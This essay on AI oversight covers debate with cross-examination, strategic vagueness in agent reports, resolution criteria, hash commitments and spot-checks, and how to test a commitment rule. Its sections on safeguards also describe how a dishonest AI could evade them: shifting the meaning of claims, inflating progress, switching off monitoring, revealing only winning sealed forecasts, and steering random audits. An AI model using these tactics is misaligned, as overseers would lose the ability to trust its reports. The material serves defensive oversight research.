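If the opponent disputes the second claim, the debater says that 5 counts. If the opponent objects that the two claims don't add up to five primes, the debater says that 5 doesn't count. Either defence works on its own, so a judge who sees only one of the disputes won't notice anything wrong.

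In general, the debater argues that X is true and that X implies its conclusion. But X can mean either X1, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion, or X2, which would support the conclusion but is false.

An opponent can expose the trick with the primes in one sentence. The physics debates were harder, because "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, and "displacement" also had several meanings. The judge had to compare two distant parts of the argument to notice the change in meaning, and the debaters had little space to explain it. The judge couldn't rule against everyone who used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters use them too.

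### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that one early idea was to have debaters write down every claim they might need and then use only those. This was unworkable because the list would have to cover every line of questioning an opponent might try. If each answer can lead to ten further questions and the debate lasts six rounds, the list could run to a million answers.

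Cross-examination has much the same effect but requires answers only to the questions that turn out to matter. Under this rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it.

1. The debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the system saves a copy of the debater at that point.
2. The opponent asks the copy whether 5 counts. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which answer will help.
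3. The opponent puts the same question to several more copies, which can't communicate with one another.
4. If the copies say that 5 doesn't count, the opponent disputes the claim that there are two primes. If they say that it does, the opponent disputes the step from the two claims to the total.
5. If the copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the conflicting answers.

The debater can't avoid the choice by answering at random. If each copy is equally likely to say yes or no, five copies will contradict one another about 94% of the time. If nine copies in ten would give the same answer, five copies will all agree about 59% of the time, but then the opponent knows which reading to attack. A model may also tend to say yes, so the opponent should reverse the question for half of the copies.

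Saving a copy of a language model is easy. The overseer can send the model the text of the debate up to the claim, followed by the question.

Cross-examination, which in theory extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, can also reduce the judge's work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* adds it to the fully written-out arguments described earlier, and the judge then checks only the step that the opponent disputes. The judge's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling an argument from one million steps to two million adds hardly any checking.

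### Where cross-examination can fail

A dishonest debater may refuse to be pinned down, for example by replying that the question is badly framed. Barnes and Christiano answer that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. They still thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

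Honest copies can also contradict one another. If an honest model answers an obscure question one way 80% of the time, two copies will disagree 32% of the time. A rule that any contradiction loses the debate would therefore encourage dishonest debaters to ask obscure questions. The judge should count a contradiction only when the argument depends on the disputed point.

The method may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies give matching answers that its opponent can't predict, but the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and Christiano compared this to teams playing rock-paper-scissors, and suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning that under any set of strategies, some player could do better by switching. Even after cross-examination has fixed the meaning of every claim, obfuscated arguments can keep the opponent from finding the false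 one.

The evidence that cross-examination works is informal. Barnes and Christiano reported that it seemed to help in several practical examples, but their debaters were people, and a person can't be saved as a copy. Instead, when a debater seemed to have changed the meaning of an earlier statement, they went back to that round, had the debater choose one meaning, and replayed the debate from there. This depended on the person playing the dishonest debater acting in good faith.

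The closest experiments with language models test something simpler. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had one model question another to detect factual errors. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that takes a model's answer and explanation and writes yes/no follow-up questions, along with the replies a consistent model would give, so that a different reply reveals an inconsistency. Such questioning can find errors in a model's claims, but it doesn't show whether a dishonest debater would lose if its opponent could question earlier copies of the debater.

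Vagueness is also a problem when only one AI is arguing. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancy experiments with people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An overseer with a single agent can still question saved copies of it. If the agent promises to "clean up the log folder", the overseer can ask copies saved at that moment whether this includes deleting files that have no backup. It is better to ask before the work starts, because the overseer can then write the answer into the commitment.

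### Why vagueness pays

An AI can be vague without being confused or careless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what a well-informed sender will tell a receiver who has to act on the message. In the version of the model that economists call cheap talk, the sender gives up nothing to send a message, and nobody checks it.

Suppose an agent knows what fraction m of a job it has finished, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent sends the overseer a message, and the overseer then forms an estimate y of m. The overseer wants the estimate to be right, so its loss is (y − m)². The agent wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, so its loss is (y − m − 0.1)².

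The overseer can't take exact numbers at face value, because an agent that has finished 50% would then report 60%. Sobel and Crawford prove that in equilibrium the sender reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals the true value lies in. With a bias of 0.1, there can be at most two intervals. If the boundary between them is a, the overseer estimates a/2 after the lower message and (1 + a)/2 after the higher one. An agent exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between these two estimates, so the estimate it would like best, a + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

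a + 0.1 = a/2 + 1/4, which gives a = 0.3.

The agent can therefore credibly say "less than 30%" or "more than 30%", and the overseer will estimate 15% or 65% respectively. An agent that has finished 25% wants the overseer to believe it has finished 35%. It still says "less than 30%", because an estimate of 15% is closer to 35% than an estimate of 65% is.

A third message would not work. The same condition requires each interval to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, so three intervals would have a total width of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the whole range is only 1. With a bias of 0.01, seven messages would be possible. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the overseer would learn nothing from any message.

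A message can be binding and still be imprecise. If an overseer locks "more than 30% finished" in a log that nobody can alter, the message will be true whether the agent has finished 31% of the task or all of it.

Checking can make precise reports possible. Suppose the overseer later measures m and penalizes the agent by k times the squared error in its report. If the overseer believes the report, an agent that exaggerates by x has a total loss of (x − 0.1)² + kx², which is smallest when x = 0.1/(1 + k). With k = 9, the agent exaggerates by only one percentage point. But the overseer can apply this penalty only if the agent has reported a number and they have agreed how to measure progress, such as by the share of the 27 criteria in a sprint contract that the program meets.

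### Loose plans in human science

Preregistrations show how vague commitments can be even when most of the people writing them mean well. In *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) examined 105 plans, mostly from psychology, and checked whether each was specific (covering every phase of the study), precise (open to only one interpretation) and exhaustive (ruling out anything the plan doesn't mention). Even a statement that sounds definite, such as "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", can leave open which of the scale's questions will count and how to combine the answers.

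Bakker and colleagues scored each plan on 29 choices that a researcher could exploit. A choice scored 0 if it was left open, 1 if partly restricted, 2 if settled, and 3 if the plan also ruled out alternatives. The median score was 0.57 for the 53 plans that used a form with little guidance and 0.81 for the 52 that used a structured form with 26 questions. The best plan scored only 1.47. A randomly chosen structured plan scores higher than a randomly chosen plan of the other kind about three times in four (Cliff's delta = 0.49).

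The structured form helped most where it asked a direct question.

| Choice | Did the structured form ask about it? | Little guidance: plans that left it open | Structured form: plans that left it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a positive result | Yes | 85% | 2% |
| How to treat missing data | Yes | 81% | 29% |
| What to do if the data violate the test's assumptions | No | 96% | 85% |
| Which estimation method and software to use | No | 96% | 90% |

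The researchers chose their own forms, so the more careful ones may have preferred the structured form. Staff had also checked the structured plans for completeness. The scores were low partly because the coding was strict, since a 3 required an explicit statement such as "we will only use this method". But strict coding can't easily explain why the two trained coders who read each plan agreed on how many hypotheses it contained in only 14% of cases.

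*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the detail in a pre-registration affects the published results. It uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, and 39 of the 83 registered studies had no analysis plan. The table shows the probability that a statistically significant result was published, divided by the probability for a result that wasn't significant. A ratio of 1 would mean no publication bias.

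| Trials | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Not registered in advance | 1.67 |
| Registered in advance | 1.65 |
| Registered without an analysis plan | 2.09 |
| Registered with an analysis plan | 1.38 |

Registration alone made no visible difference. Among registered trials, results close to the 5% significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had an analysis plan.

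This is weaker support for precise wording than it seems. The analysis was exploratory, and trials with a plan didn't have significantly fewer of these marginal results than unregistered trials. When Brodeur and colleagues coded whether each registration described its outcomes specifically or vaguely, they found no clear link between specific descriptions and less p-hacking (p = 0.268). The vague registrations matched 74% of the published estimates, compared with 68% for the specific ones, presumably because a phrase such as "health outcomes" fits almost anything a medical trial might measure. An overseer who scores an agent by how much of its report matches its plan would therefore reward vague plans.

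### Numbers instead of words for uncertainty

Words for probability are especially easy to reinterpret. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, describes a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

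No attack came that year. A forecast of 20% would have received a Brier penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% a penalty of 0.64, so nobody can score the phrase without first deciding what probability it meant. An agent that decides this after the event can always choose a probability that makes its forecast look good.

An overseer who wants to keep probability words such as "likely" in a commitment should print numbers beside them. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in 24 countries with statements from climate reports (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and adding the numerical range reduced the gap.

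### Writing the resolution criteria

A number is useful only if everyone agrees on what it refers to. An agent that says "The server will very likely restart cleanly" leaves open how sure it is, what "cleanly" means and who decides. The resolution criteria should specify all three before the restart.

| Question | Wording |
|---|---|
| What has to happen? | The login page loads and a test account can log in |
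| When? | Within five minutes of the restart command, and at every check during the next hour |
| Who or what decides? | The monitoring system's record, which the agent can't edit |
| What doesn't matter? | Warnings in the server's own log |
| What if nobody can tell? | The forecast doesn't count, unless the agent caused the gap in the record |
| How likely is it? | 90% |

The fifth answer needs the exception, because otherwise an agent that expects to fail could switch off the monitoring. The fourth answer counts a restart with three warnings as clean. Another overseer could decide otherwise, as long as the criteria are clear in advance.

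Bakker and colleagues' results suggest asking an agent these questions one by one instead of telling it to be specific. The criteria should also end with a sentence that rules out any other evidence, such as "No other evidence will count as a clean restart."

### Testing the wording on two readers

The author of a commitment is badly placed to notice its ambiguities, because the author already knows what it is supposed to mean. The overseer can test the wording on others before the work begins:

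1. A person or a second model invents 20 possible outcomes. About half should keep the commitment and half should break it, and many should be close to the line.
2. Two readers who had no part in writing the commitment classify each outcome as "kept" or "broken", without consulting each other.
3. The overseer compares their answers and rewrites whatever caused a disagreement.
4. The readers classify a new set of outcomes, since the revised wording may fit only the old ones.
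5. The overseer locks the final wording together with the classified examples.

Suppose the readers produce these results for the restart.

| | Reader 2: kept | Reader 2: broken |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1: kept | 9 | 2 |
| Reader 1: broken | 1 | 8 |

They agree on 17 of the 20 outcomes, or 85%, but two readers who guessed would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Reader 1 says "kept" 55% of the time and Reader 2 says it 50% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50% of outcomes. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

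(0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often regard 0.70 as good enough for coding data, but it is a poor result for a commitment, because an agent that can influence the outcome may aim for the cases on which readers differ. When 0.70 is estimated from only 20 outcomes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

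The three disagreements are therefore more useful than the score. Perhaps the test account logged in only on the second attempt, the server went down for two minutes between checks, or a colleague shut it down on purpose after half an hour. Adding one sentence to the criteria for each case can resolve it.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all outcomes are kept or nearly all are broken. If both readers call 18 of 20 outcomes kept, and each calls a different one of the remaining two broken, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero.

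Readers can also agree on whether a criterion was met when the criterion leaves out something the overseer cares about. If the server restarts on time but loses a day of customer orders, both readers will say that the agent kept the commitment in the table. The overseer should therefore separately mark which of the 20 outcomes would be acceptable. If the readers disagree with each other, the wording is unclear, and if they disagree with the overseer, the commitment is about the wrong thing.

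This procedure takes time, so it makes most sense for commitments that an agent will make repeatedly or that cover serious risks. For a routine task, the overseer might have two copies of a cheap model classify five outcomes. But two copies of the same model may misread a phrase in the same way, so models from different developers are better.

### Precision and honest uncertainty

A commitment can describe an event precisely without claiming that it is certain to happen. Requiring precision therefore doesn't punish honest systems, which are often unsure what will happen, or favour those willing to bluff. "There is a 50% chance that the test account can log in within five minutes" is precise and admits complete uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know how many users a restart will log out can give a range, such as 200 to 400, and say it is 80% sure that the number will fall within it.

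An agent could make sure the result falls inside its range by giving an enormous one. To prevent this, the overseer can set a penalty equal to the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If 450 users are logged out, the penalty for a range from 200 to 400 is 200 + 10 × 50 = 700, while the penalty for a range from 0 to 10,000 is 10,000. Raising the upper end by one user adds one point for width but removes ten points if the result is above the range. The agent should therefore stop raising it when it thinks the chance of a higher result is 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 10% on each side and covers the 80% that the overseer asked for.

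Debaters can also challenge uncertain claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a form of cross-examination in which one debater states a probability for the next step of a computation. The other can accept the number and let the debate continue, or stop and dispute it, in which case the verifier settles the dispute using random samples. For example, if a debater claims that 70% of security experts would consider a log entry harmless and the true figure is 50%, a random sample of 100 experts would very probably expose the error.

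The objection is stronger when the agent doesn't yet know which questions it will face. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, describes a study by Van Drimmelen and colleagues (2024), who observed medical researchers running a registered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, and they couldn't have registered choices they didn't know they were making. A stricter form might have prompted them to register some of these choices, but no form can list them all.

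If an overseer insists on an exact answer at that stage, the agent has to invent one. It might promise to discard measurements above 500 milliseconds without having seen what normal measurements look like. It is better to let the agent write "not yet decided" and say what information it needs and when it will decide. The agent can then explore and make the decision before it sees the results it will be judged on, and it loses nothing by waiting. It can't wait until the results are in and then count its choice as part of the original commitment.

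## Storing and revealing a commitment

Once the wording is settled, someone has to record the commitment where any change would be noticed, and reveal it at the right time. A model's statement that it has made a choice isn't enough, because in an ordinary chat, a choice that hasn't been written down usually doesn't exist anywhere.

### Choices that were never made

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A chat model starts each turn from the text of the conversation so far, and that text was identical in every run, so it held no record of which option the model had picked. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers ranged across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about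 99.9% of the probability. The models could keep a secret choice only if it was already in the text.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this in longer conversations. A model either hosted Hangman, where the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters, or played a patient with a hidden illness, questioned by a medical student. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they asked for the secret. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular word or illness, drawn from five candidates that fitted everything the model had said. A run counted as consistent if the model confirmed only the secret it had named and had not revealed it earlier. The table shows the range across four open-weight models, with 50 runs for each.

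| What the model could draw on | Consistent runs, Hangman | Consistent runs, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four memory systems that retrieve earlier parts of the conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Retrieval helped little because the secret was never in the conversation. The private note worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning and took up roughly a tenth of the space. It worked best when software made the model update the note every turn. When updating was left to the model, consistency on Hangman fell to between 12% and 78%.

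The same problem occurs in a commercial product. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games with ChatGPT Voice, which had to think of a five-digit number and score guesses by how many digits were right and in the right place. After each turn, a program worked out which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT said in every game that it had chosen a number, but its answers ruled out every possible number by the fourth to seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685, which it then rejected. At the end of each game, ChatGPT was asked for its number. In four games it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten.

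Five games on one account are too few to give a reliable failure rate. A contradiction can expose a missing commitment, but a host can also pass such a test without having committed to a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no number and gives whichever answer leaves the most numbers possible for the secret. It never contradicts itself, but the player needs 8.37 guesses on average, compared with 5.92 against an honest host. Another simulated host answers each time as if its secret were a random number from those still possible, and its games are just as long as an honest host's.

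The private note doesn't solve this, because a model that can rewrite its note can also change its secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a procedure called Commit-Score-Reveal that takes the secret out of the model's hands:

1. Software draws a random number and stores it where the model can't read it.
2. The software publishes a fingerprint of the number before the first guess.
3. For each guess, the software calculates the score and the model only reads it out.
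4. At the end, the software reveals the number, and the player checks it against the fingerprint.

The paper does not report a test with a live assistant, but the scores will be consistent whatever the model does. A random number is fine for a game, but a commitment requirement needs the model's own answer. An overseer therefore has to change the first step so that the model writes out its answer and the software stores it.

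### Binding and hiding

The fingerprint in the second step is a cryptographic commitment. It is binding, and it is also hiding, which means nobody can learn its content before the reveal. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the usual method of joining the message to a random value and publishing the hash of the combined value.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256, so an agent that has published a hash can't later pass off a different text as the original.

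A hash alone doesn't hide a short message. Suppose an agent forecasts whether a server will restart cleanly and publishes the hash of "yes" or "no". Anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. Forecasts in whole percentages are hardly safer, because there are only 101 of them to try.

The random value, called a salt, prevents this. The software draws a salt of 128 random bits, hashes it together with "yes", and keeps the salt secret until the reveal. A rival testing "yes" now has to try it with every possible salt. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 salts, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. At the reveal, the software publishes the word and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the software loses the salt, nobody can open the commitment, so the salt needs a backup.

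The overseer should also keep the whole hash. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's procedure, the assistant announces only the first eight characters, and the full hash can appear on a screen. Eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion combinations, so a dishonest host could try different salts until another number produced the same eight characters. This would take an ordinary computer minutes at most.

### When a log is enough

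An overseer who runs the agent often doesn't need cryptography. If the agent submits its forecast through a tool that timestamps it and writes it to a log the agent can't edit, the forecast is binding. Access controls can hide the entry from a grader until the outcome is known.

A hash is useful when the people checking the commitment don't trust whoever stores it, or mustn't read it yet. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, faced both problems. They wanted to show that Anthropic's model had found serious flaws in widely used software, but most of the flaws were still open to attack. They published hashes of their reports and promised to release each report once the disclosure process for its flaw was complete.

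A hash also needs a reliable date. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes forecasts whose hashes are timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. Within one organisation, sending the hash to an outside auditor would also establish its date.

Ordinary software should compute the hash, because the calculation has thousands of small steps and one mistake gives a completely different result. A model that calculates the hash in text, or makes up something that looks like one, may fail the final check even though it kept its commitment. The software should also generate the salt, because a model's seemingly arbitrary choices follow patterns. In *Forty Questions* (2026), 25 one-word answers to prompts such as naming a mammal or a bird identified which of 94 models had written them with 96% to 98% accuracy. If a model invented its own salt,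 a rival could ask another copy of the model for thousands of "random" salts and test each one against the hash.

### Opening only the winners

Suppose an AI has to forecast three yes-or-no events, which have eight possible combinations of outcomes. The AI seals a forecast for each combination, waits, and reveals only the one that came true. The hash matches and the date is right, so the AI appears to have predicted all three events. With ten events it would need 1,024 sealed forecasts, which a computer can produce in well under a second.

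If an event has eight possible outcomes, an AI could commit to a separate forecast for each and later open only the correct one. Making each commitment harder to alter does not prevent this selective disclosure. The overseer has to record how many commitments the AI makes and require it to open them all, which would reveal the seven wrong forecasts. Any commitment left unopened should count as a failure. Otherwise, an AI that guesses at random could file one forecast per event, open only the correct ones, and appear never to be wrong.

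*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a forecasting competition that allows each AI agent one commitment per round. Anyone can register an agent, so a developer could enter eight and later advertise whichever did best. The limit should therefore apply to whoever controls the agents. The rule also has to allow for honest withdrawals. In *Sealed bets*, a list withdrawn before anyone has seen it stays on record, and a later entry notes that it was withdrawn.

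People can select which results to show without intending to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems and discloses that, for some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed about 83% of the time. A reader who sees only the chosen proof can't tell whether it reflects the 30% rate or the 83% rate.

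### Checking part of a long record

An agent may need to commit to a record too long for anyone to read, such as a million lines of experimental results. If it publishes a single hash of the whole file, it has to hand over the whole file to prove what any line contained. A Merkle tree lets it prove what one line contained without handing over the rest.

The software hashes each line, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million lines take 20 rounds. The agent publishes only the root. To open one line later, it reveals that line and 20 other hashes, one from each round, and the overseer uses them to recompute the root. If anyone has altered the line, the result won't match the published root. Each line needs its own salt, because opening one line reveals the hash of its neighbour,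 and someone could guess a short neighbour from its unsalted hash.

The overseer picks the lines to check at random, and only after receiving the root, as with the conference schedule. If 1% of the lines are false, 100 random checks will find at least one of them about 63% of the time, and 300 checks will do so about 95% of the time. A single false line will usually go undetected, as with the sub-claims in debate.

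The agent must not be able to influence which lines are drawn. Suppose a formula picks the 300 lines from the root, and 1% of the agent's lines are false. The agent could change a meaningless line, recompute the root, and see which lines the formula would now pick, repeating this until none of them were false. A draw would miss every false line about one time in 20, so the agent would need only about 20 tries. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem, in which strangers' computers run a language model and commit to its internal values. It chooses the values to check with a verifiable random function, whose result nobody can predict but anyone can confirm.

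Random lines may also be the wrong ones to check. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, wanted to detect when a company secretly runs a different model from the one its customers pay for. They first considered checking whether a randomly chosen internal value followed from the values that feed into it. This worked badly because the discrepancies typically appeared only in the late layers of the network. So they started at the output and checked one value in each layer back to the input. In their experiments, this always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. It gives less certainty than a full cryptographic proof but takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

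An overseer can do the same with an agent's report. If the report gives an error rate of 2%, the overseer can check the calculation, then some of the results it used, then the raw output behind those results. This tests the error rate more directly than checking 300 lines from all over the log.

### What a valid seal proves

If the hash matches, the record hasn't changed since its date, but it may have been false from the start. Carlini and colleagues point out that their hashed files "could be empty" and the hashes wouldn't show it. If an agent invents a test result and then commits to it, the hash will still match, so the testing software, not the agent, should write the results to the log. A matching hash also doesn't show that a forecast was sincere, since that depends on how the overseer scores it.

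*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a commitment proves little if it comes too late. When a company commits to a model, the commitment guarantees that customers get the same model the auditor tested. But if the company sees the test data before committing, it can train the model on the right answers to those cases, plus near-copies of the cases with answers that suit the company. In one attack, the model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before anyone draws the test data.

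### Who may look before the reveal

The best time to open a commitment depends on what each party could do with it.

| Commitment | Judge | Opponent | Later copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a debate | Once both sides have committed | Once it has committed to its own answer | At once, if they have to defend it |
| Simultaneous opening argument | Once both sides have submitted | Once it has submitted its own | At once, if they continue the debate |
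| Forecast | After grading the outcome | After the outcome | After the outcome, if they can affect it |
| Plan | Before the work starts | No opponent | At once, if they carry it out |
| Early answer, for comparison | After the final answer | No opponent | After giving their own answer |

A judge who has to approve a plan must be able to read it. Sealing a forecast keeps the grader and the people who could affect the outcome from reacting to the forecast.

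An opponent needs to know which answer it is arguing against, but it shouldn't be able to copy that answer before committing to its own. Hiding the text doesn't fully prevent copying. In Foresight Arena, the hash covers the round, the forecasts and the salt, but not the agent's identity. Unless the system rejects duplicates, a rival could submit another agent's hash, wait for that agent to reveal its forecasts and salt, and then reveal the same ones. Including the agent's identity in the hashed text prevents this.

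Later copies of a model tend to follow a commitment they can see, so a copy asked for a second opinion shouldn't see the first answer. But when an agent is carrying out a plan in a long task, the software should show it the recorded plan again before each major step, because the original may have dropped out of the text the model can still read.

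## Testing whether the requirement improved oversight

A well-worded, securely stored commitment may still not help the judge. To find out, the overseer needs to run a trial on questions with known answers, changing only whether the commitment is required.

### Changing only the rule

Suppose the overseer has records of several hundred server crashes with known causes. In each case, an AI reads the logs and names a cause, a second model argues against it, and a judge who doesn't know the true cause accepts or rejects the AI's final answer. The overseer runs every case twice, with the same first answer, models, judge and number of speeches. The AI must keep the cause it named when the rule is on, but may change its answer after hearing the second model when the rule is off.

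The AI should write down its first answer in both versions of the trial, with and without the rule. Models change an answer less often when they can see it, so if only the AI bound by the rule wrote one, the trial couldn't separate that effect from the effect of the rule.

The trial needs many wrong first answers, and they should be the AI's own mistakes, since judges catch errors more easily when the errors were assigned to the AI. For each run, the overseer records whether the final answer was right and whether the judge accepted it. The final answer matters because an AI that is free to change its answer may correct its first mistake.

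Having the judge answer some questions alone is also worthwhile, because a commitment rule might improve a debate that the overseer would do better without. When Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, debate had little or no advantage over an unaided judge on questions that didn't depend on an article hidden from the judge.

The behaviour the rule restricts must also be able to affect the verdict. In the three pairings where a critic helped the judge, Elasky and colleagues found that removing every speech after the opening ones left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A rule about later speeches could hardly have made a difference in those pairings.

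### Two kinds of error

Judge accuracy, the obvious measure, can be high even when the judge checks nothing. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often.

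The overseer should therefore report both the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Suppose the rule raises rejection of wrong answers from 60% to 75% but lowers acceptance of right ones from 90% to 80%. The table uses the earlier formula to calculate accuracy for three possible shares of right answers.

| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Accuracy, rule off | Accuracy, rule on | MCC, rule off | MCC, rule on |
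|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 79.5% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 78% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 75% | 77.5% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The rule breaks even at 60% because a loss of 10 points on 60% of the answers cancels a gain of 15 points on the other 40%.

The last two columns show the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Kenton and colleagues used it in their 2026 training experiments because it depends less than accuracy does on the mix of right and wrong answers. But the mix still matters. The rule lowers the MCC in the first row and raises it in the other two, so no single score can replace the two rates.

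Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much higher an AI scores when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. In the version of their score that uses squared errors, this difference is twice the gap between the judge's belief in a right answer and in a wrong one, so it is zero for a judge who believes everything. If we use acceptance rates for these beliefs, the requirement widens the gap in the example from 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, however often the AI is right. The requirement could therefore give a model in training slightly more reason to be right while making current verdicts less accurate.

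If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the rule rejects 15 more wrong answers and 90 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it may well when the agent is about to delete a database. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is also the worse error in training, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting right answers only withholds a reward.

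### How many cases the trial needs

Small trials can't detect modest effects. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To distinguish an accuracy of p₁ from p₂ under these standards, each arm of the trial needs about

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent cases, where m is the average of p₁ and p₂. For 70% and 75%, that is about 1,250 cases per arm.

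The changes in the worked example are larger and easier to detect. Each arm needs about 150 wrong answers to show the improvement from 60% to 75%, and about 200 right ones to show the decline from 90% to 80%. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the overseer would have to run 1,500 ordinary cases per arm to collect 150 wrong answers. The overseer can use fewer cases by selecting 150 wrong and 200 right answers from past records, measuring the two rates, and then calculating accuracy for the real mix of right and wrong answers.

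Judging the same questions with the rule on and off further reduces the number of verdicts needed, because both arms then contain the same hard questions. Suppose the rule turns 10% of verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. The gain is still five points, but about 470 questions are enough, which means 940 verdicts instead of 2,500. The reduction is smaller when the judge is less consistent. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% but the two verdicts on each question are unrelated, 40% of the questions will have one right verdict and one wrong one, and the overseer will need 1,250 questions again. People remember questions they have already judged, so different people should judge the two versions, which also makes the reduction smaller.

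Repeating a question many times doesn't produce independent cases. If an overseer collects ten verdicts on each of 125 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,250 verdicts contain about as much information as 450 independent ones.

### People and models as judges

Most oversight trials use models as judges because models are cheap. The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows the risk of assuming that models judge as people do. It compared 507 people with several models on 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known technologies. Each person chose the statement they believed, read a debate or questioned a consultant over three rounds, and chose again.

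Judges' confidence is a poor measure of whether a protocol worked. Of the 92 people who read a debate about their own pair of statements and had no discussion afterwards, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 did the reverse, which raised the share who were right from 41.3% to 57.6%, as mentioned earlier. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while it rose only from 58 to 68 among those who read a debate.

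The debate group may have started low by bad luck, in which case some people would have improved just by guessing again. No group answered twice with nothing in between, which would have tested this. But two other groups also read debates and gave a second answer before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, 58 of the 324 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 25 did the reverse, raising accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%, an increase that bad luck at the start can't explain.

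The models could already state many of the facts. To leave more room for their answers to change, the researchers also ran versions in which the prompt gave the judge a true or false belief about the technology. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No belief supplied | True or false belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
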